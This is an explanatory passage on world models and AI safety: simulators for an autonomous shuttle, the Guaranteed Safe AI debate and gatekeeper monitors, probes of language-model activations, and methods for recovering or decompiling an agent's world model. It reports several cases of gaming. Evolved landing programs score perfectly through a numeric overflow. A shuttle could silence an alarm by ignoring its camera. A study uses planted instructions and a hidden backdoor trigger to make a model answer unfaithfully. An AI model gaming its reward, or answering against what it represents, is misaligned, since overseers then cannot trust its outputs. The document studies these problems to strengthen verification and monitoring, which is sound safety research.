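Networks can also pass these checks for poor reasons. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule for negations and gives the same answer however someone words the question. Training a model to pass particular checks could therefore make it more consistent without making it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues saw something like this when they adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o mini to remove the guaranteed profit. The adjusted forecasts did better on the rules the adjustment targeted,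 but they did not reliably do better on other rules or at predicting actual outcomes.

Passing many different checks is stronger evidence than passing one. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that violated the rule for conditional probabilities less often tended to make more accurate forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on one set the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Part of the relationship may be due to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

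### Finding the cause

When the crude shuttle simulator calculates a distance of 10 m using one step and 8.75 m using two, an engineer can check the other variables to find the fault. The speed after one second is 5 m/s either way, so the fault must be in the line that updates the distance, which multiplies the length of each step by the speed at the start of that step. If the engineer uses the average of the speeds at the start and end of each step instead, both calculations give 7.5 m. In a large simulator the search can take far longer, but the engineer can still record every variable at every step and find the first one that goes wrong.

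Explaining the taxi network's contradictions took much more work. Beckmann and colleagues had to find a direction for each of thousands of intersections, choose suitable layers out of 48, and make edits to test whether the network used those directions. They then attributed 93.5% of the illegal turns to four kinds of failure. Most involve overlap between intersections, which no single weight causes.

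Their most direct remedy was to strengthen the signal for the correct intersection after every move. This raised the share of long rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so almost a third of the pairs still failed. The remedy also requires someone to use a street map outside the network to supply the taxi's true position throughout the ride.

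## Where do designed simulators fall short, and what can only a reading of the network supply?

An Othello program fully specifies the game, so researchers can safely judge a network against it. A shuttle simulator only describes a road, and some environments are too open for anyone to describe. The simulator also has no record of how the driving network interpreted the scene, so an engineer who needs to know that has to look inside the network.

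### The gap between simulation and the test track

A three-year Swedish research project tried to measure how far simulated vehicle tests differ from physical ones. Its partners ran five use cases both in simulators and with a Volvo XC90 on a test track, then compared the results. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) lists 17 difficulties that the project's experts named in a workshop and a survey. The paper gives no overall figure for the gap, but its findings help explain why one is hard to produce.

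All ten survey respondents had struggled to make simulated sensors match physical ones. Real sensors distort signals and miss obstacles, especially in bad weather, but the partners had to work with idealised sensor models that do neither. Suppliers know their sensors' weaknesses but treat them as trade secrets, so they share a detailed model only as a black box, if at all.

A flaw like this could invalidate the shuttle's safety case even if the braking model is correct. Suppose the simulated camera detects a pedestrian the moment they step out 20 m ahead, and the shuttle stops after 15 m. If the real camera takes an extra 0.8 s in heavy rain, the shuttle travels another 8 m before it reacts, so it needs 23 m to stop and hits the pedestrian. More simulated cases would never reveal this, because the simulated camera doesn't have that delay.

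The track data had faults too. Sensors failed and left gaps in the recordings, and the simulated and real recordings used different time steps. The partners could run each scenario so few times that one expert doubted whether any statistically significant conclusion was possible. Nine of the ten respondents also had trouble finding a meaningful measure of the gap. One pointed out that the UN's proposed framework leaves open how to choose measures and thresholds for a particular use. The European regulation also leaves room for choice by letting manufacturers propose their own tolerance. These are the opinions of a small group from one project, though they had seen most of the problems in other projects too.

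### Searches that find the simulator's errors

A simulator error that rarely matters in ordinary tests can determine the outcome when a computer searches the simulator for the best result. In the 1990s, the software engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to develop programs that brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The scoring rewarded low forces on the aircraft. Some programs produced a force so large that the number didn't fit in the memory set aside for it and was recorded as zero. These programs received a perfect score, although they would have caused a disaster in a real landing.

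Even small random errors mislead a search. Suppose engineers compare 100 braking programs for the shuttle, all of which would really stop it in 15 m. The simulator's prediction for each one is off by a random amount between −1 and +1 m, so on average the simulator is right. The lowest of the 100 predictions will typically be about

14 + 2/101 ≈ 14.02 m

The engineers would pick that program for a nonexistent advantage of almost a metre. With more candidates, the winner's error would be closer to the full metre.

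Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in learned world models, where a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. They add that a model is useful for evaluating a system only if it is independent enough of that system. If the shuttle's network learned to exploit an error in the simulator it trained in, a test in that simulator would reward the exploit again.

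### Worlds that nobody can write down

The shuttle simulator can be small because people understand braking. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that most serious AI risks involve things that people cannot model nearly so well. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, for example, a developer would have to model the minds of the people it reaches. The developer can't know who they will be, because the recipient might post the answer online, use it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. It is also unclear what the proof should count as misinformation, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

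Biology is similarly difficult to simulate. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body, possibly over years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating it would also require measuring the body's initial state.

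Dickson mainly criticized Guaranteed Safe AI, the proposal to verify AI systems against a safety specification and a mathematical world model. Dickson argues that even successful formal proofs cover little. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the onboard software would not make the Perseverance Mars rover's lander fail. But one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. The proof did not cover the other risks, including those of the physical landing.

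Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be inexact as long as it allows too many futures rather than too few. For example, scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in, without simulating a whole body. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

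Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was at the workshop where the proposal was drafted and turned down co-authorship, is much less optimistic. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology that such proofs require to a thousand years of progress. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that the DNA example was far more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine will not make any others. That is much easier to prove, because it concerns a machine that people designed. But the board would still have to decide which sequences are safe without help from the proof.

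Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that a cautious model can be useful. The shuttle illustrates the problem. Suppose the model lets anyone on the pavement step into the road at any moment, and someone is standing at the kerb 3 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.6 s and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle can only guarantee to stop in time if it is travelling at about 3 m/s:

stopping distance = 3 × 0.6 + 3²/(2 × 4) = 1.8 + 1.1 = 2.9 m

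On a busy street it would have to slow to 11 km/h. To let it go faster, the engineers would have to assume something about how pedestrians behave, and that assumption might be wrong.

Ammann proposes dealing with wrong assumptions by monitoring the system while it runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simpler backup when the two don't match. In one version, the verifier only has to show that the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian 20 m ahead, and the backup needs up to 18.5 m to stop. The network may keep control for another 0.1 s, which leaves 19 m, but not for 0.2 s, which would leave only 18 m.

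Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but objects that a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair criticism of the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" but a weaker one of the proposal itself, which guarantees safety only if the model is right, and includes the monitor to check that it is. Dickson similarly takes the proposal to claim a failure rate of zero, but Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that its specifications can set a limit on the probability of harm.

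The two sides mostly agree about open-ended domains. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for problems that depend on what individual people do, or for chatbots, because language is too open-ended to specify safety formally. It suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. A critic in the comments asked what fraction of economically valuable work such areas would cover, and nobody gave an estimate. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to narrow domains when they discuss feasibility and to powerful AI in general when they argue for the programme's importance, and called the programme "vaporware". A defender replied that the proposal was less than a year old and nobody had promised major results by then.

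### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

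In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, and moved the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. David Dalrymple, then the director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, now the director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

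According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes. It now prioritises cybersecurity, where it funds eight research projects. Some first-round work on physical systems continues, including models of pharmaceutical supply chains based on interviews with more than 80 professionals. Ammann wants to return to areas such as energy and transport as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

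ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress, so the change is not a concession to Dickson. But the programme's first results will now come from checking software, where Dickson also expects formal proof to help because people wrote the rules. Success there would not show that anyone can write an adequate model of a street or a conversation.

### How much of the world a test needs

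A simulator for testing an AI agent can leave out anything that makes no difference to that agent. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, work out how far this simplification can go. The title refers to the thought experiment of a brain in a vat that receives artificial signals and can't tell them from real ones. They start from the agent's interface, which gives the probability of every series of outcomes for every series of actions:

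P(outcomes up to time t | actions up to time t)

An agent, however intelligent, cannot distinguish the original world model from any other that produces the same interface. A designer can therefore choose the model that best suits the purpose of the test.

For example, a robot might draw cards from a shuffled deck and see only whether each is red or black. It can draw another card or return them all and reshuffle. A full simulator would track the order of the deck, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possibilities. A smaller simulator can produce the same interface by tracking only how many red and black cards are left. Each count runs from 0 to 26, so 27 × 27 = 729 states are enough. With r red and b black cards left, the next card is red with probability r/(r + b). But the smaller simulator doesn't represent individual cards, so nobody can use it to find out where the seven of hearts was.

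Rosas and colleagues show that a model may need less memory if it uses quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but can be negative. For example, a three-sided coin could have quasi-probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1. An agent that can't distinguish the last two sides sees one outcome with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which are ordinary probabilities. But no experiment could produce the third side on its own −10% of the time. So the model gives the correct probabilities for what the agent sees, even though its hidden states don't describe anything that could happen.

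Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose. One kind uses the least memory. Another contains exactly what an agent could learn from its own actions and observations, which helps researchers judge what to look for inside the agent. A third can be run backwards from a bad outcome to its possible causes, but only in some environments. The shuttle's engineers may therefore need a fast simulator for a million routine tests and a more detailed one to investigate a crash.

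Designers who know the interface can use the theory to work out what they can safely omit. But the theory gives no method for finding the interface of a real street, so the gap between simulation and reality remains.

### Correct behaviour from a wrong picture

An agent also turns inputs into outputs, so the same reasoning applies to it. Two agents can behave identically in every test while keeping track of different things.

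Suppose every pedestrian in the shuttle's simulator steps out at a zebra crossing. One network brakes because it detects the pedestrian, while another has learned to brake at white stripes and doesn't represent the pedestrian. The simulator records a safe stop for both. A test with a pedestrian away from a crossing would expose the second network, but someone has to think of that test. An engineer who probed both networks and found no representation of the pedestrian in one would have good reason to run it.

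A reading can also help engineers decide what to fix after a simulated collision with a pedestrian. The network needs better perception if it failed to detect the pedestrian, and better decision-making if it detected the pedestrian but did not brake.

Advocates of Guaranteed Safe AI might answer that reading the network is unnecessary if a gatekeeper checks every action. Ammann says the approach makes no guarantees about large AI models themselves. If the gatekeeper's world model covers everything that could happen, nobody has to know what the network represents. The argument for reading the network is therefore strongest where the gatekeeper's model is incomplete or nobody can write one.

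### Reading facts that a language model gets wrong

Conversation is one such domain, and researchers have found cases in which a language model's activations were more accurate than its answers. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) gave a model short texts about two people and tried to decode from its activations where each person lived, what they did for a living and what they liked to eat. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

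A probe for every possible fact would be impractical because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Feng and colleagues instead trained four linear probes on the activations at layer 20, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe outputs either a value, such as "Laos", or a result meaning that none is present. The probes can detect "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" in a text, but they can't identify who lives where.

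To match them up, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding about how language models link words. The activations for a word contain one part for its meaning and another that ties it to related words:

activations for "Alice" = meaning of "Alice" + link 1

activations for "Laos" = meaning of "Laos" + matching link 1

The researchers erased the difference between the links for Alice and Bob, so the model could only guess which of the two lived in Laos and was right half the time. They then found which pairs of small changes to the activations would make it answer correctly again, which gave them a measure of how strongly any two words belong together. Because the measure comes from the model's own behaviour and not from labelled examples, they hoped it would also work on unfamiliar texts.

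The probes were trained only on stilted sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy", then tested on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the number of facts in both the decoded and true lists, divided by the number in either. If the probes decode six facts and five are among the six true ones, they score 5/7, or 0.71. On the stories and translations, the probes scored within 10% of a reference method that prompts a model for the facts.

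In the most important tests, Feng and colleagues led the model to answer incorrectly through instructions planted in the text, a hidden trigger from earlier training, or gender bias. In all three cases, the decoded facts were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models often represent a text correctly but then answer unfaithfully. Someone who saw only the answers could not have distinguished this from a failure to understand the text.

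The experiment used one fairly small model, two people per text and short lists of possible values, so it doesn't show that such readings are reliable in open conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma that separated true from false answers, but it reversed when the model played a role. The two results may be compatible, since a model could accurately represent who lives in Laos while its representation of which answer is "true" changes with the role. Nobody has tested both kinds of probe on the same conversations.

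The facts in these texts also never change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested language models on descriptions of seven boxes whose contents change during the text. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the end of the text found no consistent record of what was in all the boxes. A monitor that looks for a complete, current picture of the world in one place may therefore find nothing, even if the model can work out the contents of any particular box when asked.

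### How far the case for reading goes

The forum post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes the most ambitious case for reading world models. It argues that researchers could make a very capable AI system safe if they could perfectly read and edit its world model, even if they could not read or edit anything else in the system, including its plans and goals.

The main reason to read a world model out of a neural network is to define goals in terms of things in the world and not just sensor readings. A shuttle trained to keep its pedestrian alarm silent could succeed by ignoring its camera. If engineers could find the network's concept of a pedestrian, they could train the shuttle to keep actual pedestrians safe. They might also keep the world model and build a new decision-making system around it.

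The post gives two reasons to expect world models to be easier to read than goals. First, many parts of the system have to use the same information about the world, so it should be in a consistent format. Second, according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of summarising the world are so efficient that people and machines should both arrive at them. If both are true, researchers could decode the format once and then read the whole world model, instead of interpreting features one at a time.

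The post itself cites evidence against a single, consistent store of knowledge. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model followed the edit in conversations about the tower but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. The post suggests that researchers may have missed the unified model, or that one forms only in more capable systems. The post's argument also applies better to the system's store of concepts than to the process that simulates what happens next. So even if the argument is right, reading the network might provide a much better description of the state but not the transition rule.

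One commenter argued that a network could learn any of several concepts that roughly match the same human one, depending on its training. The author replied that this would contradict the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the post assumes. Another commenter was confident about reading concepts such as "chair" but not "human values", because many accounts of people's values fit the same behaviour. A third noted that even if the hypothesis holds, people can read a concept only if it is natural, the AI has learned it faithfully and humans can understand it.

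Another objection was that two agents with identical world models can want opposite things. The author agreed, and explained that the plan is to use the concepts to build or retrain an agent, not to infer an agent's goals from them. This answer depends on near-perfect access to the world model, which nobody has for any large network.

A probe can help a safety case by showing what the network registers in the scene in front of it, whereas a simulator predicts what could happen in scenes that its builders thought of. If a laser on a shuttle measures a pedestrian at 12 m while the probe indicates that the network registers an empty road, a monitor can start braking before the network makes a visible mistake. The laser alone could trigger the brakes, but the probe also shows that the network has missed the person. Engineers would first have to show that the probe works in those conditions and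 on the current version of the network.

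## Can a read-out world model be turned into a simulator?

A probe that reads a gap of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s from the shuttle's network gives a simulation a starting state but no rule for what happens next. Researchers have looked for that rule in an agent's choices and in a network's weights. Others propose having a language model write it, or training models whose rules a verifier can check. The first two methods have worked only in small, simple worlds. The last two produce a model of the road, which may differ from whatever the network uses.

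The rule also has to be causal. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes representations, predictors and causal models. A representation compresses observations into usable variables, a predictor specifies what is likely to happen next, and a causal model specifies mechanisms, so it can be used to answer questions about interventions. A probe reads out a representation. Dreamer, a well-known learned world-model module, is a predictor, and its internal states need not have a causal meaning. Engineers need a causal model to work out what the shuttle would do with weaker brakes.

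### Questions that reveal an agent's odds

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices between goals determine the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error. Similarly, someone who would rather bet on at most 7 heads in 10 tosses than on more than 7 reveals something about how likely they think heads is. The procedure for recovering the probabilities uses only the agent's choices, so it works even if nobody can see the activations.

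The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses each action from the goal and the history so far, with no randomness. A goal is either a sequence of stages, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of stages in its longest sequence. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

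Suppose engineers want to know p, the probability that the shuttle stops before a foam barrier if it brakes fully at 12 m/s on a wet test track. They offer the shuttle two goals, both of which require it to return to this situation and brake fully ten times. If it starts by flashing its left indicator, it must then stop in time on at most k of the ten attempts. If it starts by flashing its right indicator, it must stop in time on more than k. Braking gently can't improve its chances, because both goals require full braking.

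The number of stops in time, X, follows a binomial distribution. If p is 0.7, the best possible chances are:

| k | Left: at most k stops | Right: more than k stops | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The engineers raise k until the shuttle switches from right to left. With k* for the value at the switch and N for the number of attempts in each goal, they estimate

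p̂ = (k* − ½) / N = 6.5 / 10 = 0.65

With 100 attempts per goal, a perfect agent switches at 70, and the estimate is 0.695. The shuttle never has to make these attempts, because the engineers only record which indicator it flashes. They recover the whole transition rule by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

A less capable agent may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it may pick a goal with only half the better goal's chance of success. In the example it could then switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, which gives estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. For goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that

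|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1, so a goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. At that depth, with p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.42 / 160), or about 0.05.

The bound is much weaker for rare events, which often matter most in a safety case. If the brakes fail once in a thousand attempts, the same calculation allows an error of 0.0035, more than three times the probability of failure. To reduce the error to a tenth of that probability, the engineers would need an agent that can handle goals with about 125,000 attempts. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent may never have learned such rare transitions.

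Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down any single transition probability from the choices of an agent that plans only one step ahead, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. Such an agent has to know only which action is best. It would brake rather than coast whether braking works 90% of the time and coasting 50%, or braking works 9% of the time and coasting 5%.

### From the theorem to a driving network

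Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 100, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.16 on average for the least experienced agents and 0.03 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 barely reduced the error, probably because most of what remained was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error stayed low.

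These agents contained an explicit model of their world and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the questions can recover a model from an agent that has one. Only the theorem supports the claim that a capable agent trained without an explicit model must also contain a world model.

Larger worlds need far more questions. In a world with 12,800 states, as many as there are cases in the shuttle's grid, and five actions, there are

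12,800 × 5 × 12,800 ≈ 819 million

possible transitions. Finding each switch among 100 values of k takes about seven questions if the engineers halve the range each time, so they would need more than five billion answers. The shuttle's network also has no way to take such questions. It receives camera images and a destination, and nobody can ask it to stop in time on at most seven attempts out of ten. Some research agents do accept goals written in the formal logic that the theorem uses, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying the procedure on them.

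The error bound also depends on δ, which is hard to establish independently. To calculate it, the engineers would have to compare the agent with the best possible agent, whose success rate depends on the true transition probabilities. They could instead put an upper limit on δ by measuring how often the agent succeeds, since the best possible success rate can't exceed 1. But while doing so they could directly count how often the shuttle stops in time.

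Under the theorem's assumptions, the recovered rule describes the real environment, whatever the agent believes about it. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent is instead assumed to act almost optimally according to its own model of the world, the same questions recover that model, including its mistakes. This might be more useful for a safety case, because engineers could compare the recovered model with a simulator and look for situations in which the agent expects to stop but the simulator predicts a collision.

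Either version gives the effects of actions but does not settle what would have happened in a particular past event. The figure of 0.7 averages over everything that differs between wet-road attempts, so an investigator can't use it to determine whether the shuttle that hit the barrier this morning would have stopped at 10 m/s. The rule also doesn't determine which of two variables causes the other when both change at the same moment. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt recovers more of this structure, but it requires an agent that adapts to many changes in its environment, not just to new goals. According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, the choices of such an agent, if near-optimal, identify the graph of causes in almost all worlds that meet the theorem's conditions.

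The procedure avoids one weakness of probes because the engineers name the states and actions themselves. "Barrier ahead at 12 m/s" therefore means the same thing after an update, although the engineers have to ask all the questions again. They can also check their estimates for consistency, because they estimate the probability of each outcome of an action separately and these probabilities must add up to 1. If the estimates for the only three outcomes are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.20, they add up to 1.10, so at least one is wrong.

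### From weights to code

Engineers who can see a network's weights can try to rewrite its computation as a program. This is easiest for a recurrent network, which reads its input x one item at a time and carries a hidden state h from step to step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

These equations have the same form as the two that define a simulator, with f as the transition rule and g as the output rule. But f and g are neural networks, and h is a list of unlabelled numbers.

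In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. It first looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function in different coordinates, so MIPS chooses coordinates in which the weights are simple and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. An update that changes the coordinates can also stop a probe from working, even if the network's behaviour stays the same.

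Next it looks for discrete values in the hidden states. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, in this case the current digit of the sum and the carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning the two-bit labels to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Other networks store whole numbers at regular intervals. If the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5:

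state = 1.5 × number + 0.2

Once the states have labels, a look-up table can describe everything the network does, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. For binary addition, with x and y for the next two digits and c for the carry, correct formulas are

digit = 1 if an odd number of x, y and c are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if at least two of x, y and c are 1, otherwise 0

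An engineer can check these formulas on all eight combinations of x, y and c. The program applies the same formulas at every position, so this check shows that it adds numbers of any length correctly. Testing the original network on millions of sums could not show the same for the network.

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of numbers into a new list, and it produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. They had discarded every task that a network failed to learn perfectly, so the 52% success rate applies only to networks that had mastered their task. No network has mastered driving in this sense, and distances and speeds do not naturally fall into a few clusters.

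### Programs from transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They use a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. They prove that a GPT-2-style transformer has an exact translation into this language if the operation that rescales its activations can be replaced by a linear one. The exact program is too large to read, because its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore remove the parts that hardly affect the output and, where possible, replace learned matrices with simple rules such as "attend to the same symbol".

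The method often produced short, readable programs from small networks when those networks still worked on inputs longer than the ones they were trained on. One program finds the most common symbol by counting, and another checks brackets by tracking how many are open. The method failed on networks that did not generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues think those networks rely on more entangled mechanisms that do not resemble a program. If the pattern holds more widely, the chess networks that became unreliable after move 150 would be poor candidates for translation, and Othello-GPT might be too, because of its many local rules.

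A translation counts as faithful in this study if the program gives the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. This is a reasonable standard for learning how a network works, but it is too low for a program that replaces the network in a safety case. On up to one input in ten, the program could predict that the shuttle brakes when the network would drive on.

Researchers have translated individual parts of large language models into programs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) searches for programs that imitate attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a transformer draws on at each point. These programs could replace a substantial fraction of the heads without changing the model's behaviour much. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead extracts readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer", an architecture designed to make translation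 easier. This method does not apply to the network already driving the shuttle, so a manufacturer would have to train a new network of that kind to use it.

Even a perfect translation simulates the network, not the world. The program contains the world's transition rule only if the network computes it. Engineers who translated the orbit network, which seems to fit ellipses, would get a program that fits ellipses but doesn't contain the law of gravity. A faithful translation of the network in a shuttle that brakes at white stripes would contain a rule about stripes but none about pedestrians.

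That would still be valuable evidence. The engineers could read the rule and see that it would fail away from a crossing, even if they had not thought to test it there. They could also run the program with a road simulator, using the program to make the shuttle's decisions and the simulator to compute their consequences. If the network were updated, they would have to translate it again, because the old program would describe only the old version.

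### A simulator that a language model writes

Engineers can also ask a language model to write a simulator from observations, without using the network's weights. *Opening the AI black box* includes an early comparison of the two methods. Michaud and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in January 2024, examples of the same 62 tasks and asked it for Python programs. It solved 30, including 11 that MIPS could not, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo could not. Language models have since become far better programmers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method would do better now.

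Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes using such programs when an agent meets something new. In the example, a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked. A language model revises the robot's task description and writes a program describing how the warehouse now behaves, in PRISM, a language for systems that involve chance. A verifier checks the program against the task description, for instance by calculating how likely a collision is, and returns any counterexamples to the language model for another attempt. The robot then plans with the resulting program and collects new experience, and the cycle repeats. Delgrange reports no experiments and notes that the generated programs may be inconsistent.

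Observed transitions can rule out a bad program, but they rarely single out a good one. Suppose a language model sees three dry-road stops in the shuttle's log: 6.6 m from 6 m/s, 10.4 m from 8 m/s and 15 m from 10 m/s. It might write either of these programs:

Program A: distance = 0.5v + v²/10

Program B: distance = 2.1v − 6

Program A is the usual braking formula and matches all three stops. Program B matches the first and last stops and is off by 0.4 m on the middle one, so both pass a test with a tolerance of 0.5 m. At 12 m/s, A predicts a stopping distance of 20.4 m and B predicts 19.2 m. With a pedestrian 20 m ahead, A predicts a collision and B predicts a safe stop. A verifier given B would prove that the shuttle stops in time, because it checks the program only against the specification, not against how the shuttle actually brakes.

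An engineer who read the two programs would reject B at once, since it gives a negative stopping distance at 2 m/s. The main advantage of a written program over a learned module that fits the same log is that engineers can find such errors by reading it. A machine wrote the first draft, but the program is in effect a designed simulator. It has named variables, engineers can run it from any state, and all the checks for designed simulators apply to it. Under the European rules, a manufacturer would also have to document and validate it like any other simulation tool.

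The program does not show what the driving network uses. A language model trained on physics textbooks may write the correct braking formula for a network that has learned something else. Still, a probe can read the state that the network represents, and the program can compute what follows from it. If the probe reads a gap of 20 m and a speed of 12 m/s, program A predicts a collision. If the network keeps driving without braking, the engineers know that it represents the relevant facts and is not acting on them. This may be the most practical way to make a read-out world model run, though the transition rule comes from outside the network.

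The term "code world model" has two meanings. It can mean a program that predicts an environment, like the ones above, or a neural network trained on records of running programs to predict how each line of code changes the program's variables. Meta released a language model of the second kind, called CWM, in 2025. Such a network models a computer running code. Its model of that computer is in its weights, so inspecting the model requires a probe or one of the other methods in this section.

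### Learned models that a verifier can check

Some environments are too complicated for a person or a language model to describe in code. Delgrange proposes more broadly to train world models that a verifier can analyse while they are still learning. The agent compresses what it observes into a simpler set of states, learns a transition rule for them, and chooses its actions using the same states. The verifier checks this simplified model and reports how far its conclusions should hold in the real environment.

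How far they hold depends on the abstraction error, which is how much the simplified world's transition probabilities and rewards differ from the real ones. Suppose the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.001 at every step. These errors can add up, so over 30 steps its probability of a collision is off by at most 30 × 0.001 = 0.03. If the model predicts a risk of 1%, the real risk is at most 4%. A read-out world model has no comparable bound, because a probe's accuracy does not limit the error of later predictions.

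The calculation fails if the error is larger in a region where nobody has measured it. In another of Delgrange's examples, a robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive through there. Delgrange wants the model to keep a separate, continually updated error estimate for each region, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. Current methods for estimating abstraction error are cautious. They usually assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state, and neither is true when the robot turns into the shortcut.

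Delgrange also suggests building on safe policy improvement, in which the agent keeps a set of world models that fit its data and changes its behaviour only if the change is an improvement in all of them. This guards against confident mistakes in any one model, as with the two braking programs. Existing versions need a lot of data and do not scale to large environments.

An abstraction error bound does not give the model's variables meanings that people understand. A group that includes researchers at the University of York starts from meanings instead. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. It combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form that both people and machines can check. For the shuttle,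 one chain of links might run from fog to the distance at which the camera detects a pedestrian, and from there to a speed limit. If fog cuts that distance to 12 m, the shuttle has to be able to stop within 12 m:

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 12, so v ≤ 8.7 m/s

An engineer can change the fog and trace the effects through to the limit. Zou argues that today's predictive models cannot reliably answer questions about the effects of such changes. Zou and colleagues illustrate the approach with driving examples, using it to analyse hazards and derive safety requirements. The approach has the strengths of a designed model but also its main weakness, which is that someone has to justify each causal link. It could give a learned model a structure to fit, but it does not extract that structure from a network.

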